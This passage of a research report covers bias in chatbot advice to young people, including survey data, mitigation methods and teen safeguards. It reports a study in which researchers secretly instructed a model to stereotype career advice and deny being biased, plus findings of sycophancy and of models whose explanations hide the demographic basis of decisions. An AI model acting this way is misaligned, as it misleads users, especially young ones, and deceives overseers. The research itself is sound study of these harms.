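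The table adds three more surveys, one from the United States (McBain, Cantor and colleagues, *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, 2026), one covering a single British university (University of Bath, *One in four students turn to AI for mental health support*, 2026) and one from New Zealand (Netsafe, *Generative AI And Young People In Aotearoa New Zealand*, 2026).

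| Survey | Who answered | What they used AI for | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Okechukwu and colleagues | Students in England, mostly aged 11–18 | Mental health support in the past year | 2.7% of all respondents |
| UNICEF Innocenti | Internet users aged 12–17 in 10 countries | Advice about things that worry them | 11% of AI users |
| McBain and colleagues | Americans aged 12–21 | Advice when sad, angry, nervous or stressed | 19.2% of all respondents |
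| Internet Matters | British children aged 9–17 | Advice of any kind | 23% of chatbot users |
| University of Bath | 2,020 of its students | Mental health support in the past six months | About 25% of all respondents |
| Netsafe | New Zealanders aged 13–24 | Advice or emotional support | 30% of all respondents |

### Why the figures differ so much

Some of these percentages cover everyone surveyed, while others cover only people who use AI. UNICEF's 11% is a share of the 38% of children who had used AI, so about 4% of all the children surveyed had asked it about a worry. Internet Matters' 23% is also a share of AI users, and equals about 15% of everyone it surveyed.

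The wording matters even more, because "advice" can include a question about hairstyles, while "mental health support" suggests something more serious. In the Internet Matters survey, only 3% of chatbot users gave emotional help or therapy as a reason for using one. That is about 2% of all the children surveyed, close to the 2.7% in England.

Okechukwu and colleagues think the structure of their survey also lowered their figure. Their questions were about getting support, and AI appeared in a list with websites and specialist services. Many other surveys begin with questions about AI and then cover what people use it for. A student who complains to ChatGPT after a row with a friend might mention it in the second kind of survey but leave it out of the first because they don't think of it as support.

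Age and timing explain some of the remaining variation. In the American survey, 24.1% of those aged 18 to 21 had asked for emotional advice, compared with roughly 10% of those aged 12 to 14. The overall figure was 13.1% in the team's previous survey, which used slightly different wording. The English and UNICEF figures date from early 2025 or earlier, so both probably understate current use.

The choice of respondents can matter too. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* reports that 40.4% of the first-year applied psychology students surveyed had some experience of using chatbots for mental health support, but psychology students are not typical respondents. Dolan (2026), in *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*, cites a review in which published estimates of such use ranged from 3% to 70% of AI users, a spread the reviewers attributed to inconsistent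 definitions.

No figure in the table is specific to questions about careers, partners or money. The 2.7% figure is too narrow, since a student who asks which subject to drop isn't seeking mental health support. The broader figures include many questions too trivial for bias to matter. The Digital Wellness Lab's survey of American and Brazilian teenagers has a closer figure, but it combines college planning with topics such as health.

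Some stereotyped groups also use AI more. In England, the odds of using it for mental health support were more than three times as high for Asian students as for white students, after adjustment for other differences. Trans and gender-diverse students and students who often went short of food were also more likely to use it. In the American survey, the odds of use were about twice as high for girls and young women as for boys and young men. If models gave these groups worse advice, it would harm some of the people most likely to ask for it.

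### How far they trust the answers

Many children trust chatbots' advice. In the Internet Matters survey, 51% of those who had used a chatbot were confident that its advice was true. Two in five had no concerns about following it, and another 36% weren't sure whether they should be concerned. Among vulnerable children, a group that includes those with special educational needs, half had no concerns. One 16-year-old girl told the researchers, "I feel like I've never really not trusted it."

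These percentages combine ages 9 to 17, so they don't show whether a 13-year-old trusts a chatbot more than a 17-year-old does. Most platforms set a minimum age of 13, but 58% of the children aged 9 to 12 had used a chatbot.

UNICEF's data also suggest that few children worry about bad advice from AI. On average, 15% named it as a concern, though the figure ranged from 5% to 41% across countries. This is weak evidence that children trust the advice, because UNICEF also put the question to children who had never used AI, and 23% of all the children gave no opinion on any of the concerns listed.

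Helpfulness ratings are also a poor measure of trust. McBain and colleagues found that 91.7% of young Americans who had asked for emotional advice considered it helpful, compared with 55.9% in England. Much of that gap probably comes from the different answer options. The Americans could choose "very", "somewhat" or "not helpful", and two-thirds chose "somewhat". The English students had a neutral option, "neither helpful nor unhelpful", which 31.4% chose. McBain and colleagues also warn that high ratings may reflect sycophancy, since people tend to like advice that agrees with them.

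Teenagers can also be sceptical. Boys in the Internet Matters focus groups had caught chatbots miscounting the letters in "strawberry" and getting the calories in a McDonald's meal wrong. One 16-year-old concluded that "you can't really trust it that much". But a 14-year-old who had also noticed mistakes said they didn't much change how he used chatbots.

Young people who are sceptical about AI in general may still expect it to be unbiased. *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* surveyed 69 students about using AI as a therapist. Eighteen fully supported the idea and 28 opposed it, citing its lack of empathy and the risks to privacy. Yet the benefits students named included "consistent and unbiased support". Some young people may therefore turn to a chatbot partly because they expect it to be fairer than a person.

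### Why bias is hard for them to notice

The boys caught mistakes that anyone could check by counting letters or looking up a menu. A 17-year-old girl has no similar way to check whether nursing belongs above engineering on her list. She sees only her own answer, so she can't tell whether her gender affected it.

Bias is easier to see in AI-generated pictures than in career advice. Internet Matters cites research by the Alan Turing Institute in which children reported that these pictures show white men by default. A child can notice this alone by asking for several pictures of doctors, but to find bias in career advice, they would need to compare it with advice given to others.

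Young people have little experience against which to check the advice. An adult who reads that she should ask for a $70,000 salary may know what her colleagues earn or remember her last negotiation, but someone applying for a first job usually can't draw on either.

Young users may also already hold the stereotype. In *Does language and consequently LLMs amplify gender stereotypes?*, Wössner (2026) summarises research in which children as young as two and a half could tell stereotypically male jobs from female ones. She also describes a 2017 study by Bian, Leslie and Cimpian of children aged 5 to 7. From the age of 6, girls were less likely than boys to associate their own gender with being "really, really smart", and they began to avoid games meant for such children. By the time a girl asks a chatbot about careers, she has known these ideas for most of her life, so a list with nursing at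 the top may look like common sense to her.

Young people can know a stereotype without believing it. A girl who has often heard that engineering is for boys may be quicker than her brother to suspect a chatbot of repeating it. The research on small children doesn't show whether teenagers more often believe the stereotype or suspect the chatbot.

Other people could spot problems that the user misses if they knew about the advice. In the American survey, 63.3% of those who had asked for emotional advice had told nobody, and only 16.4% had told a trusted adult. Parents may also not know what to look for, since only 12% of the parents in UNICEF's survey had used AI themselves. But 92.1% of the English students who used AI for support had also sought help elsewhere, so most of them heard other views, even if the friend or teacher they asked didn't know what the chatbot had recommended. Young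 people may also be more open about career questions than about their feelings.

### An experiment with student essays

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether a biased model affects what students write about somebody else's career. They recruited 123 undergraduates with an average age of 23, most of them close to graduating. Each student read a short biography of an invented graduate and wrote that person a career plan of at least 200 words. The plan had to name the most suitable career and discuss the graduate's strengths, preferred way of working and likely difficulties.

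The researchers wrote four biographies, each with a female and a male version that differed only in name and pronouns. Each biography included two "agentic" experiences, which involve independence and achievement, and two "communal" ones, which involve helping and cooperating. One graduate, for example, had built a working circuit, started a photography business, helped flood victims and counselled new students.

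Forty students wrote without AI. Another 41 had help from Llama 3.3 70B, which had hidden instructions to avoid stereotypes and base its suggestions on the graduate's experience, skills and interests. The other 42 used the same model with instructions to regard men as natural leaders and women as naturally supportive, to suggest stereotypical jobs, and to deny being biased. None of the students knew the study was about gender.

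The first hypothesis was that the biased model would widen the gap in how agentically students described men and women. A classifier measured this by labelling every sentence as agentic or communal. The second hypothesis was that students using the biased model would more often choose a stereotypical occupation, meaning one where more than 60% of American workers share the graduate's gender.

| How the students wrote | Agentic sentences about men | Agentic sentences about women | Stereotypical occupation |
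|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 75.0% | 63.2% | 45.0% |
| With the model told to avoid stereotypes | 67.6% | 64.4% | 39.0% |
| With the biased model | 72.3% | 48.1% | 71.4% |

As predicted, the gap in agentic language was larger with the biased model (about 24 percentage points) than without AI (12), and smaller with the model told to avoid stereotypes (3). In the essays, women came across as less independent and ambitious, while descriptions of men changed little.

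The comparison between the two models is convincing, but the comparison with students who had no AI is less so. The gap was 12.5 points larger with the biased model than without AI, but a rough calculation from the published averages gives a 95% interval of about −2 to 27 points, so the difference could be due to chance. Essays about women did score significantly lower with the biased model than without AI. The result for occupations was also significant (p = 0.024), but would narrowly miss the stricter Bonferroni-corrected threshold of 0.017.

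The model told to avoid stereotypes treated women and men alike, though its suggestions were not evenly balanced. Students who used it chose male-dominated occupations for 62% of the men and 60% of the women. Hossain and colleagues suggest that such a model may even reduce the stereotypes people already have, since its users chose stereotypical occupations least often, but the groups were too small to establish this.

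None of the 42 students who used the biased model reported anything unusual about its suggestions when the researchers asked afterwards. They rated the AI's influence on their choice of career at 3.50 out of 5, slightly lower than the 3.71 given by users of the other model. This is the most direct evidence here on whether young adults can detect biased advice, but the bias was hard to detect because each student wrote about only one graduate and so had no second answer to compare. The question about unusual suggestions was also optional.

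### Why an essay is not a career choice

The students had a single session to choose an occupation for a stranger they knew from a few sentences, and they would not have to live with the result. A student choosing for herself knows what she enjoys and can take months to decide, which should make her harder to influence. But she may also be anxious about the decision and rely more on advice. The experiment can't show which effect is stronger.

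The study also can't distinguish a changed opinion from copied text, because students could have the model draft the plan and then edit it. Some of the biased sentences may therefore have been the model's. Students did not accept everything it wrote, however. The biased model chose a female-dominated occupation for 93.5% of the women when it wrote essays alone, while students who used it chose one for 70%.

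The biased model was also far more extreme than an ordinary chatbot, whose developers don't instruct it to stereotype. The experiment shows what strong bias can do, but the subtler differences found in most audits could have a much smaller effect.

The task resembles some real situations, such as when teachers write references with a chatbot's help or older students advise younger ones. If a model makes a girl's reference less ambitious, the bias could affect her chances even if she never uses a chatbot herself.

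### Whether biased models change adults' views and decisions

Researchers have more evidence that biased models can influence adults, mainly on political and social questions. Hossain and colleagues cite several such experiments. Fisher and colleagues (2025) found that politically biased models shifted people's opinions and their decisions about allocating resources towards the models' position. Williams-Ceci and colleagues (2026) found that biased autocomplete suggestions changed people's attitudes to social issues, often without their noticing. Wilson and colleagues (2025) found that biased recommendations about job applicants changed people's hiring decisions.

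Suggestions that go against stereotypes may influence people less than suggestions that reinforce them. When Baumler and Daumé (2026) had a model suggest words that went against gender stereotypes, the stories people wrote with it still tended to follow those stereotypes. Wambsganss and colleagues (2023) found no gender bias in what students wrote in German with AI help, but the assistant's suggestions weren't measurably biased either, so there was little bias for the students to pick up.

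Opinions on policy are a poor guide to career choices, because people can change their minds about a policy without giving anything up or taking further action. Most of the hiring and writing experiments also concern judgements about other people. The closest evidence on people's own decisions comes from the recruitment site where women asked for higher salaries after it began to fill in a suggested figure, but that suggestion came from a form, not a chatbot. The Nature study's experiment with image searches shifted people's guesses about workers' ages, but it shows an effect only on beliefs.

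Some evidence also suggests that wording affects children. According to Wössner, job descriptions that name both the feminine and the masculine form of an occupation, as is possible in German, give children a more balanced idea of who does the job, though this doesn't show that the wording changes which jobs they choose.

These studies make it plausible that biased advice changes some choices. The effect is probably strongest when a young person has no firm view and the advice is easy to adopt, such as a salary figure for a first job. It is probably weaker for a girl who has wanted to be an engineer for years. The biases of different chatbots may also partly cancel out, because Bolzoni and Capraro found that the direction of gender bias varies between models.

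### What a lower first salary could cost

Even a small difference can add up if it lasts. Suppose a young woman asks for $2,408 less than an equally qualified man, which was the average gap in the first study of the Harvard and MIT audit. Suppose also that her employer agrees to her figure and would have agreed to his, that both get raises of 3% a year for 40 years, and that the gap never closes. She then earns less by a total of

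$2,408 × (1.03⁴⁰ − 1) / 0.03 ≈ $182,000.

This total is not discounted, so a dollar in 40 years counts the same as a dollar today. If prices also rise by 3% a year, the loss in today's money is $2,408 × 40, or about $96,000.

The estimate depends mostly on its assumptions. If she changes jobs after five years and her new employer pays the market rate, she loses only about $12,800 in total before discounting. If the first employer would have granted half of the extra money, every figure halves. If she ignores the chatbot or the employer has a fixed pay scale, she loses nothing.

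The $2,408 gap is also a doubtful starting point for a first job, since the users in that study were 35 or 45. In the 2024 audit of ChatGPT, the gap for a recent graduate was closer to $1,000. Under the same assumptions, that smaller gap would add up to about $75,000 over 40 years.

### From an answer to a choice

None of these studies gave young people biased advice about their own lives and then recorded what they did, so the studies can't show how many girls have dropped physics, asked for less pay or stayed with a controlling partner because of a chatbot's bias. It is also unclear whether the influence grows with repeated use or fades once a teenager has talked to a parent or teacher.

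Researchers can't ethically give teenagers deliberately bad career advice to test whether it changes their choices. They could instead assign some students an ordinary chatbot and others a version corrected for bias, then compare the courses each group applies for.

Such a study would have to be large. Suppose 20% of girls who used the corrected chatbot applied for engineering, compared with 18% of those who used the ordinary one. The researchers would need about 6,000 girls in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and might have to wait a year or more for the applications. A smaller study could get results sooner by recording which courses students look up after the conversation or what salary they plan to request, although students don't always do what they plan.

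## Changing models so that they give less biased advice

Developers can try to reduce a model's bias by changing its training text, by adjusting the model during post-training, or by intervening each time somebody asks a question. Several methods have reduced measured bias, but most of the tests concern yes-or-no decisions about job applicants and borrowers, so they provide only indirect evidence about whether the methods make advice less biased.

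### Balancing the training text

If nurses in the training text are mostly women, developers can add a copy of each passage with the identity cues swapped. For example, they would add "He finished his nursing degree" alongside "She finished her nursing degree", so that the word "nursing" appears equally often with both pronouns. A simple program can do most of the swapping, but retraining a large model on the result is expensive.

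Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, wrote such a program for a related purpose. It needs detailed rules because "her" becomes "him" or "his" depending on the words around it, and phrases like "Black Friday" and "White House" have to stay as they are. The program doesn't change names or subtler cues. Swapping can also produce false statements, such as one about a man recovering from giving birth.

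A different approach is to leave people out of the training examples. Demir and colleagues further trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on 10,000 requests from conversations that never mentioned a person. The resulting model treated groups almost alike, but its answers weren't very helpful.

Some evidence suggests that fine-tuning on well-chosen examples can even out a model's associations. *Controlling Distributional Bias in Multi-Round LLM Generation via KL-Optimized Fine-Tuning* (2026) measured how often a Qwen model gave each gender to people in various occupations. For British occupations, the model was on average 31 percentage points away from an even split, as if it chose one gender 81 times in 100. Fine-tuning reduced this to 8 points. The task didn't involve advice, so a model that did well on it might still recommend nursing to more girls than boys.

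### Rewarding equal answers

Post-training can undo this balance. In the same study, a standard method that teaches a model to prefer one answer over another raised the distance from an even split to the maximum of 50 points, so the model must have given each occupation a single gender every time. If the same happened with career advice, a model that put engineering first for 60 of every 100 boys and 40 of every 100 girls could end up putting it first for all the boys and none of the girls.

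Demir and colleagues found another cause in the reward model, the program that scores answers during training. They had it score identical answers twice, changing only the group mentioned in the request. The version with a man scored higher in 74% of the gender comparisons, and the version with a white person scored higher in 69% of the race comparisons. A constant difference in scores does no harm, because training only compares answers to the same request. But the reward model also gave slightly higher scores to answers written for the group in the request, so training taught the language model to adapt its answers to gender and race even when neither was relevant.

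Their best remedy works on pairs of requests that deserve the same answer:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the woman's version of a request and 16 to the man's.
2. A program swaps the gendered words in the man's answers, so that they appear to be about a woman.
3. The reward model scores both sets as answers to the woman's request. It then does the reverse for the man's.
4. Training adds a penalty for any gap between the average scores.

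For each pair of requests, the penalty is

½ × (gap under her request)² + ½ × (gap under his request)².

If both gaps are 2 points, the penalty is ½ × 4 + ½ × 4 = 4. A model could reduce the penalty just by giving men worse answers, so the researchers also kept the usual reward for quality.

Three language models then rated the written answers on content, tone, assumptions about the person's ability, and needless remarks about the person's group. Ordinary training scored worst on all four, and the new method had the best overall score without a large loss of general quality. Some bias still developed during training under every method, though more slowly. After correcting for chance, the judges' ratings agreed only modestly. Each judge was given one answer at a time, so it could not detect when the other user had been told about an extra option. A single training run took about 30 hours on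 three powerful graphics processors, for a model far smaller than those behind the main chatbots.

A simpler method, which pushed the model towards the same next word for both users, did well on multiple-choice tests but failed in written answers. A single pair of answers showed both an omission and a change of emphasis. A white user and a Black user asked how to reach a long-term savings goal, and only the white user's answer mentioned employers' matching payments into retirement accounts and paying off expensive debt. The Black user's answer recommended workshops at Black-led institutions and claimed, without a source, that Black people who save regularly reach their goals 70% faster.

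### Telling the model to ignore the group

The easiest method is to give the model an instruction such as "ignore the user's gender". Christian and Mazor (2026), in *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, tested instructions like this on 65 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to approve a loan. They recorded each model's "blind" answers to requests that didn't mention race or gender, then added race and gender and measured how far the answers moved. The table uses log odds, a scale on which a change of 0.7 roughly doubles or halves the odds of a yes.

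| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| Do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
| Ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| Decide as if you didn't know them | 5.46 | 9.24 |
| Rewrite the request without them, then answer that version | 3.81 | 7.25 |

The instructions partly reduced the average advantage of some groups, but each moved individual answers further from the answers given without demographic details. A student who gets only one answer therefore benefits little from a fairer average. In a decision about a scholarship, GPT-4.1 favoured men by default but favoured women when told to decide as if it didn't know the applicant's gender or race.

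Instructions can also stop working when a request becomes more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that anti-bias instructions nearly eliminated bias in simple hiring tests. They then added details such as a real company's name and a description of its culture, or told the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. With these changes, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. The researchers found no mention of race or gender in the models' explanations of their decisions, so asking a chatbot for its reasons may not reveal the bias. Instructions may be equally fragile in a long personal conversation, which also contains far more detail than a test question.

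*DR.GAP* (2025) replaces the instruction with a worked example of reasoning without gender stereotypes, placed before each question. This method requires no extra calls to the model. The researchers choose the example by checking that it reduces bias while keeping answers accurate. This check is hard to do for career advice because there is no correct answer to compare against.

### Removing the cues first

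Software can delete "I'm a girl" from a request, replace names and change "she" to "they" before passing it on, so that the model can't react to those cues. Christian and Mazor tried a version in which a model sends the edited request to a fresh copy of itself and reads the copy's answer. When the researchers did the editing properly, both models mostly adopted the copy's answer, and no group still had a significant advantage.

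The models were less reliable when they had to do the editing themselves. Even when told to disregard race and gender, they consulted a copy in at most 35% of cases. GPT-4.1 left gendered pronouns in 18% to 33% of the requests it sent. The method also adds a second call, which costs money and makes the user wait longer.

The same approach can reduce sycophancy in advice about quarrels. Christian and Mazor gave the models 60 disputes. To get a blind verdict, they hid which side the user was on by giving the two sides labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". The models sided with the user much less after seeing the blind verdict, though some favouritism remained. GPT-4.1 accepted the verdict 83% of the time when it favoured the user and 76% when it didn't.

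Deleting obvious cues to a person's race or gender leaves subtler ones in place. When Karvonen and Marks added a college affiliation to anonymous résumés, the models favoured candidates linked to Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those linked to Georgetown or Emory. In a conversation about careers, mentioning a girls' school or a netball team could reveal that a user is female. Removing those details too would leave the model with less information about what she enjoys.

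### Changing the model's internal activity

Developers can instead edit the model's internal numbers while it works, leaving the request unchanged. Karvonen and Marks had models process short texts about people of different races and genders, then averaged the internal numbers for each group. The difference between two groups' averages gives a direction that corresponds to gender or race. As the model read and answered each hiring request, they moved its internal numbers along that direction to the midpoint between the two groups.

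The method reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below 1 point. It also worked when the candidate's college was the only hint of their race. Two models lost less than half a point on MMLU, a general knowledge test, while two Gemma 3 models lost 1.1 and 3.7 points. Using the method requires access to a model's internal numbers, which for most commercial chatbots only the company has. It covered only Black and white people, and women and men.

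The film experiment by Yan and colleagues is closer to advice because it tested recommendations, and a similar edit weakened the effect of users' identity cues on them. *Reading Between the Prompts* used internal edits to correct a model's wrong guesses about a user's gender. When a boy's interest in clothing design leads a model to represent him as female, the edit moves the representation back to the gender he stated. Even then, the model could still give him advice based on stereotypes about boys.

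### Checking the finished answer

The last chance to reduce bias comes after the model has written its answer. *Detection, Classification, and Mitigation of Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) trained a model on pairs of more and less biased text to rewrite biased sentences while keeping their meaning. A rewriting model like this could remove "as a woman, you may prefer something less technical". But a list that puts nursing above engineering contains no biased sentence to rewrite, so the rewriting model needs a second answer to compare it with.

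For *Do LLMs Have a Gender (Entropy) Bias?*, Prabhune, Padmanabhan and Dutta (2025) collected 434 real questions from Reddit, Quora and the financial site MarketWatch: 79 about education, 129 about jobs, 137 about investments and 89 about health. They made a female and a male version of each question, sent both to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3 8B and a small DeepSeek-R1 model, and compared the answers.

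By "entropy bias" they mean a difference in how much information the two versions receive. Their main measure is Shannon entropy,

H = −Σ p × log p,

where p is the share of the text that each word makes up. With logarithms to base 2, a text of four different words has an entropy of 2, while one that uses one word three times and another once has an entropy of 0.81. Entropy measures variety of wording, which is only loosely related to usefulness. A rambling answer could score higher than a short one that gives an apprenticeship deadline. The researchers also used two other measures of vocabulary.

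They found almost no difference between women and men for whole categories. Only one of 48 comparisons was significant, fewer than expected by chance. They then asked each question 50 times per gender and tested the questions separately. The table shows the share of questions on which entropy differed significantly, which would be about 5% by chance alone.

| Topic | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Llama 3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
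|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education | 11% | 8% | 6% | 3% |
| Jobs | 31% | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Investments | 16% | 4% | 12% | 12% |
| Health | 24% | 3% | 38% | 29% |

A category can look fair because women get the richer answer to one question and men get the richer answer to another, but this balance doesn't help someone who asks only one of them. On this measure, though, GPT-4 Turbo was close to chance on every topic.

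The paper's claim that most single questions show substantial differences rests on another test, in which GPT-4o judged one pair of answers per question. GPT-4o picked one answer as more informative in at least 93% of pairs, and it more often picked the answer given to the man in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and topic. But two answers to the same person would usually differ somewhat too. The published procedure also always put the man's answer first, and models often favour the first option. Rozado (2026), in *Gender and positional biases in LLM-based hiring decisions*, found this preference in 21 of 22 models that chose between two résumés. Order alone can't explain the results, since GPT-4o preferred the man's answer in 70% to 81% of pairs from Llama 3 but only 44% to 56% of pairs from GPT-4 Turbo.

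Some individual answers clearly differed by gender. When asked how to choose a college, GPT-4 Turbo began its advice for girls with campus safety and left out the college's reputation, while its advice for boys began with academic programmes and left out safety. Students of either gender would have benefited from the points in both lists.

### Merging two answers

Prabhune and colleagues propose giving every user both the advice a model would give a woman and the advice it would give a man. The model writes a female and a male version of the question, answers each, and combines the answers. If the combined answer doesn't have higher entropy than both original answers, the model tries again, first with an instruction to make the text richer and then with one to keep as many options as possible. The user gets the highest-scoring version.

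The two answers could be merged. Suppose, for example, that a 17-year-old writes, "I have top marks in maths and biology and I like building things. Which career would suit me?"

| | Girl's version | Boy's version | Merged answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careers | Nursing, physiotherapy, biomedical engineering | Biomedical engineering, medicine | Biomedical engineering, medicine, physiotherapy, nursing |
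| Next step | Check which subjects each course requires | Apply for a paid engineering apprenticeship by January | Check the required subjects and apply for the apprenticeship by January |

The girl now learns about the apprenticeship, and the boy learns about physiotherapy. The order of the options still matters, and the published method has no rule for setting it. Here biomedical engineering comes first because it uses both subjects and involves building things. A merged answer also lacks anything both originals left out, and it may repeat a mistake from either.

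The researchers tested merging only on GPT-3.5 Turbo. The merged answers had higher entropy than both originals in 78% to 90% of cases, depending on the topic and the version of the question. This is partly because the method retries until entropy rises. They report no significant gender difference after merging, but for this model there was none at category level before merging either. Nobody tested whether people found the longer answers more useful. The method needs about five to seven calls to the model instead of one.

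### When the model needs to know

Hiding gender removes stereotypes, but it can also remove facts the user needs. Suppose a pregnant 24-year-old asks what to check before she signs an employment contract. If software deletes every sign that she is a woman, the answer may cover salary, holidays and notice but leave out maternity leave and her protection against dismissal. Merging doesn't help much, because there is no sensible male version of her question.

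Demir and colleagues tried to separate these cases before training. A language model labeled 2,582 pairs of requests, using rules developed with experts. It labeled 67% as needing the same answer, as with cooking instructions, and 15% as needing different answers. For the remaining 18%, such as requests for advice before a blind date, it labeled either approach acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that these labels are open to dispute.

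When they trained a model on a mixture, they applied the penalty only to pairs that should get the same answer. The model's written answers to questions where the group should matter stayed about as good as before, whereas ordinary training made them worse. But on multiple-choice questions that required treating groups differently, the model trained with the penalty got fewer right than the one with ordinary training. Learning to ignore gender on some questions seems to have made it somewhat more likely to ignore gender on others.

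A chatbot could also write its main advice without the identity cue, then use the cue only to add information about rights, risks or scholarships that depend on it. The pregnant woman would get the same salary advice as a man, followed by a section on maternity rights. Neither Demir's team nor Christian and Mazor tested this.

### Asking before advising

When a user hasn't said what they want, a chatbot can ask. *Reading Between the Prompts* notes that designers of dialogue systems have long personalized them by asking people about themselves, and cites work from 1989. For advice, questions about goals are more useful than questions about identity. Before suggesting careers to a student, a chatbot could ask what she enjoys, how long she is willing to study and how soon she needs to earn money.

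Two findings suggest indirectly that models would give less biased advice if they first asked the user about herself. When Due and colleagues added a favourite subject to a child's request, the subject determined the field of every suggestion. Foltyn and Olsson found that the gap in investment advice shrank as the model received more information about the investor. But none of the experiments on instructions, edited requests or internal activity let the model ask the user a question first, so they can't show how much of the bias would remain after she answered.

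Researchers could test this fairly simply by scripting a girl and a boy with identical goals, having the chatbot ask questions in half of the conversations, and comparing the gender gap in its advice with and without the questions. The questions should be the same for everyone, because a model that chose its own might ask girls about family plans and boys about pay. Asking also takes time, and a 16-year-old may not know her goals yet. In that case, the model could offer a wide range of options and suggest ways to try some of them.

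### Overcorrection

Rozado's study of hiring, rather than advice, is the clearest recent example of possible overcorrection. He gave 22 models 700 job descriptions across 70 occupations, each with two suitable résumés, one under a female name and one under a male name. He then swapped the names and asked again. The models chose the woman in 56.9% of cases, and all 22 favoured women significantly. Adding a line that stated each candidate's gender raised the figure to 58.9%. When Rozado replaced the names with neutral labels and assigned them evenly, the preference disappeared.

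When the models rated each résumé on its own, the difference was negligible (Cohen's d of 0.09). A chatbot usually advises one person at a time, so a preference that appears mainly in direct comparisons may have little effect on its advice. The models still showed the ordinary stereotype, favouring women more strongly in occupations where more women work.

Rozado could not tell whether the preference came from the original training text, post-training or something else, so "overcorrection" is only a possible explanation. Karvonen and Marks suspected that a company's statements about diversity had caused the preferences they found, but removing those statements made little difference.

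Job suggestions can reduce people to their group even when they aren't insulting. In an early study, Kotek and colleagues found that 40% of GPT-3.5's answers about the occupations of Black people relied on general ideas about diversity, compared with 14% when the request didn't mention race. Many of the suggestions for Black trans women were for activism or diversity work, while white men got jobs such as software engineer and accountant.

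Adjusting a model to favour women in general would therefore be a poor remedy. The same model might choose a female applicant over a male one and also advise her to ask for less money than it would advise a man to ask for, and correcting one bias would not correct the other.

### Why a model can pass a benchmark and still be biased

A typical question in BBQ, the multiple-choice test of stereotypes, describes two people and asks which of them is bad at maths. If the text doesn't say, the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model can learn to give that answer every time without changing which career it recommends first to a girl, because the question tests what it says about strangers rather than how it responds to the user. Like other tests with fixed options, BBQ also can't detect omissions or a discouraging tone.

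Demir and colleagues found that their model showed less bias on BBQ after ordinary post-training, but its written answers got worse on all four of the judges' measures. Developers who relied on BBQ would have concluded that training had made the model fairer.

Developers need a paired-prompt audit with open questions to find out whether a correction helps with careers advice. The test conversations should be as detailed as real ones, because realistic detail brought out the bias in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

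## Protecting young users who cannot see the bias

Most ways of catching a harmful answer depend on someone recognising the harm in a single conversation. If a chatbot tells a 14-year-old how to hide an eating disorder, one screenshot is enough to alert a parent, a journalist or a court. But if it recommends nursing to a girl, she has no reason to complain, and her parents could read the whole chat without seeing anything wrong.

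Young users cannot see the bias, so others have to look for it. Companies can test their own products on a large scale, as can regulators and researchers with access, and schools can pool the answers their pupils receive.

### What companies do for teenagers

In *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), OpenAI added principles for users aged 13 to 17 to its published rules for models. Under these principles, ChatGPT should put teenagers' safety first, encourage them to seek support offline, and neither condescend to them nor treat them as adults. It should also take extra care with topics such as self-harm, sexual roleplay, dangerous activities, body image and requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret.

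A teen version of ChatGPT followed in August 2026. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), users enter it automatically if they give an age from 13 to 17 or the company's software estimates that they are under 18. The teen version includes a study mode that guides pupils through a problem with questions. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when ChatGPT is unavailable, and they receive alerts about a few serious risks, such as self-harm.

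JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a technology commission of Virginia's legislature, describes three ways to determine a user's age: asking for a birthdate, estimating age from behaviour, and checking a document. OpenAI relies mainly on the first two. Adults it wrongly treats as teenagers can prove their age through an outside verification service.

ChatGPT's age estimates may miss many teenagers who register as adults. In *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an assessment by Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that reviews technology for children, testers posed as young adolescents on accounts registered to 19-year-olds. They sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days, about topics such as school lockers and summer camps. ChatGPT never moved them to the teen version, even when they said they were 13 and it acknowledged their age.

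Teenagers also get advice from products with weaker safeguards. Common Sense Media (2026) found that xAI's chatbot Grok was poor at identifying users under 18. The California School Boards Association (CSBA) post *New risk assessment of AI features included in Google Search details concerns* reports that users could not opt out of these features. A pupil may therefore read AI-written careers advice without choosing to use a chatbot.

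### Whether the safeguards cover stereotypes

OpenAI's under-18 principles do not list stereotyped advice among the areas that need extra care. However, OpenAI states that its general rules, including those against steering users, still apply to teenagers. The principle about condescension might also cover some biased wording, such as explaining an engineering course in simpler terms to girls than to boys.

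OpenAI's published tests for under-18s do not cover stereotypes, and OpenAI does not mention users' ages in its separate stereotype test. Adding career questions to the under-18 tests would not be enough, because they check whether each answer breaks a safety policy, and recommending nursing to a girl breaks none. Parental alerts would not reveal the bias either, because they respond to what one teenager writes. To detect it, OpenAI would need to compare the answers the teen version gives girls with those it gives boys.

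Common Sense Media's assessment did not fill this gap, although its testers sent more than 4,000 prompts before and after the launch. It rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk for under-18s, partly because the chatbot often failed to refer teenagers in crisis to help. It gave fairness a milder rating, "moderate risk", because ChatGPT referred teenagers to help more reliably for some mental health conditions than for others, and because teenagers without a linked parent got fewer protections. Neither reason concerns a difference between advice to girls and boys.

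Common Sense Media found that memory, which OpenAI's 2024 study linked to more stereotyping, was on by default in the teen accounts. It also found no detectable difference between the answers given to accounts registered to 13-year-olds and to 17-year-olds. Similar answers would avoid stereotypes about age, but the two groups may need different advice about work or borrowing.

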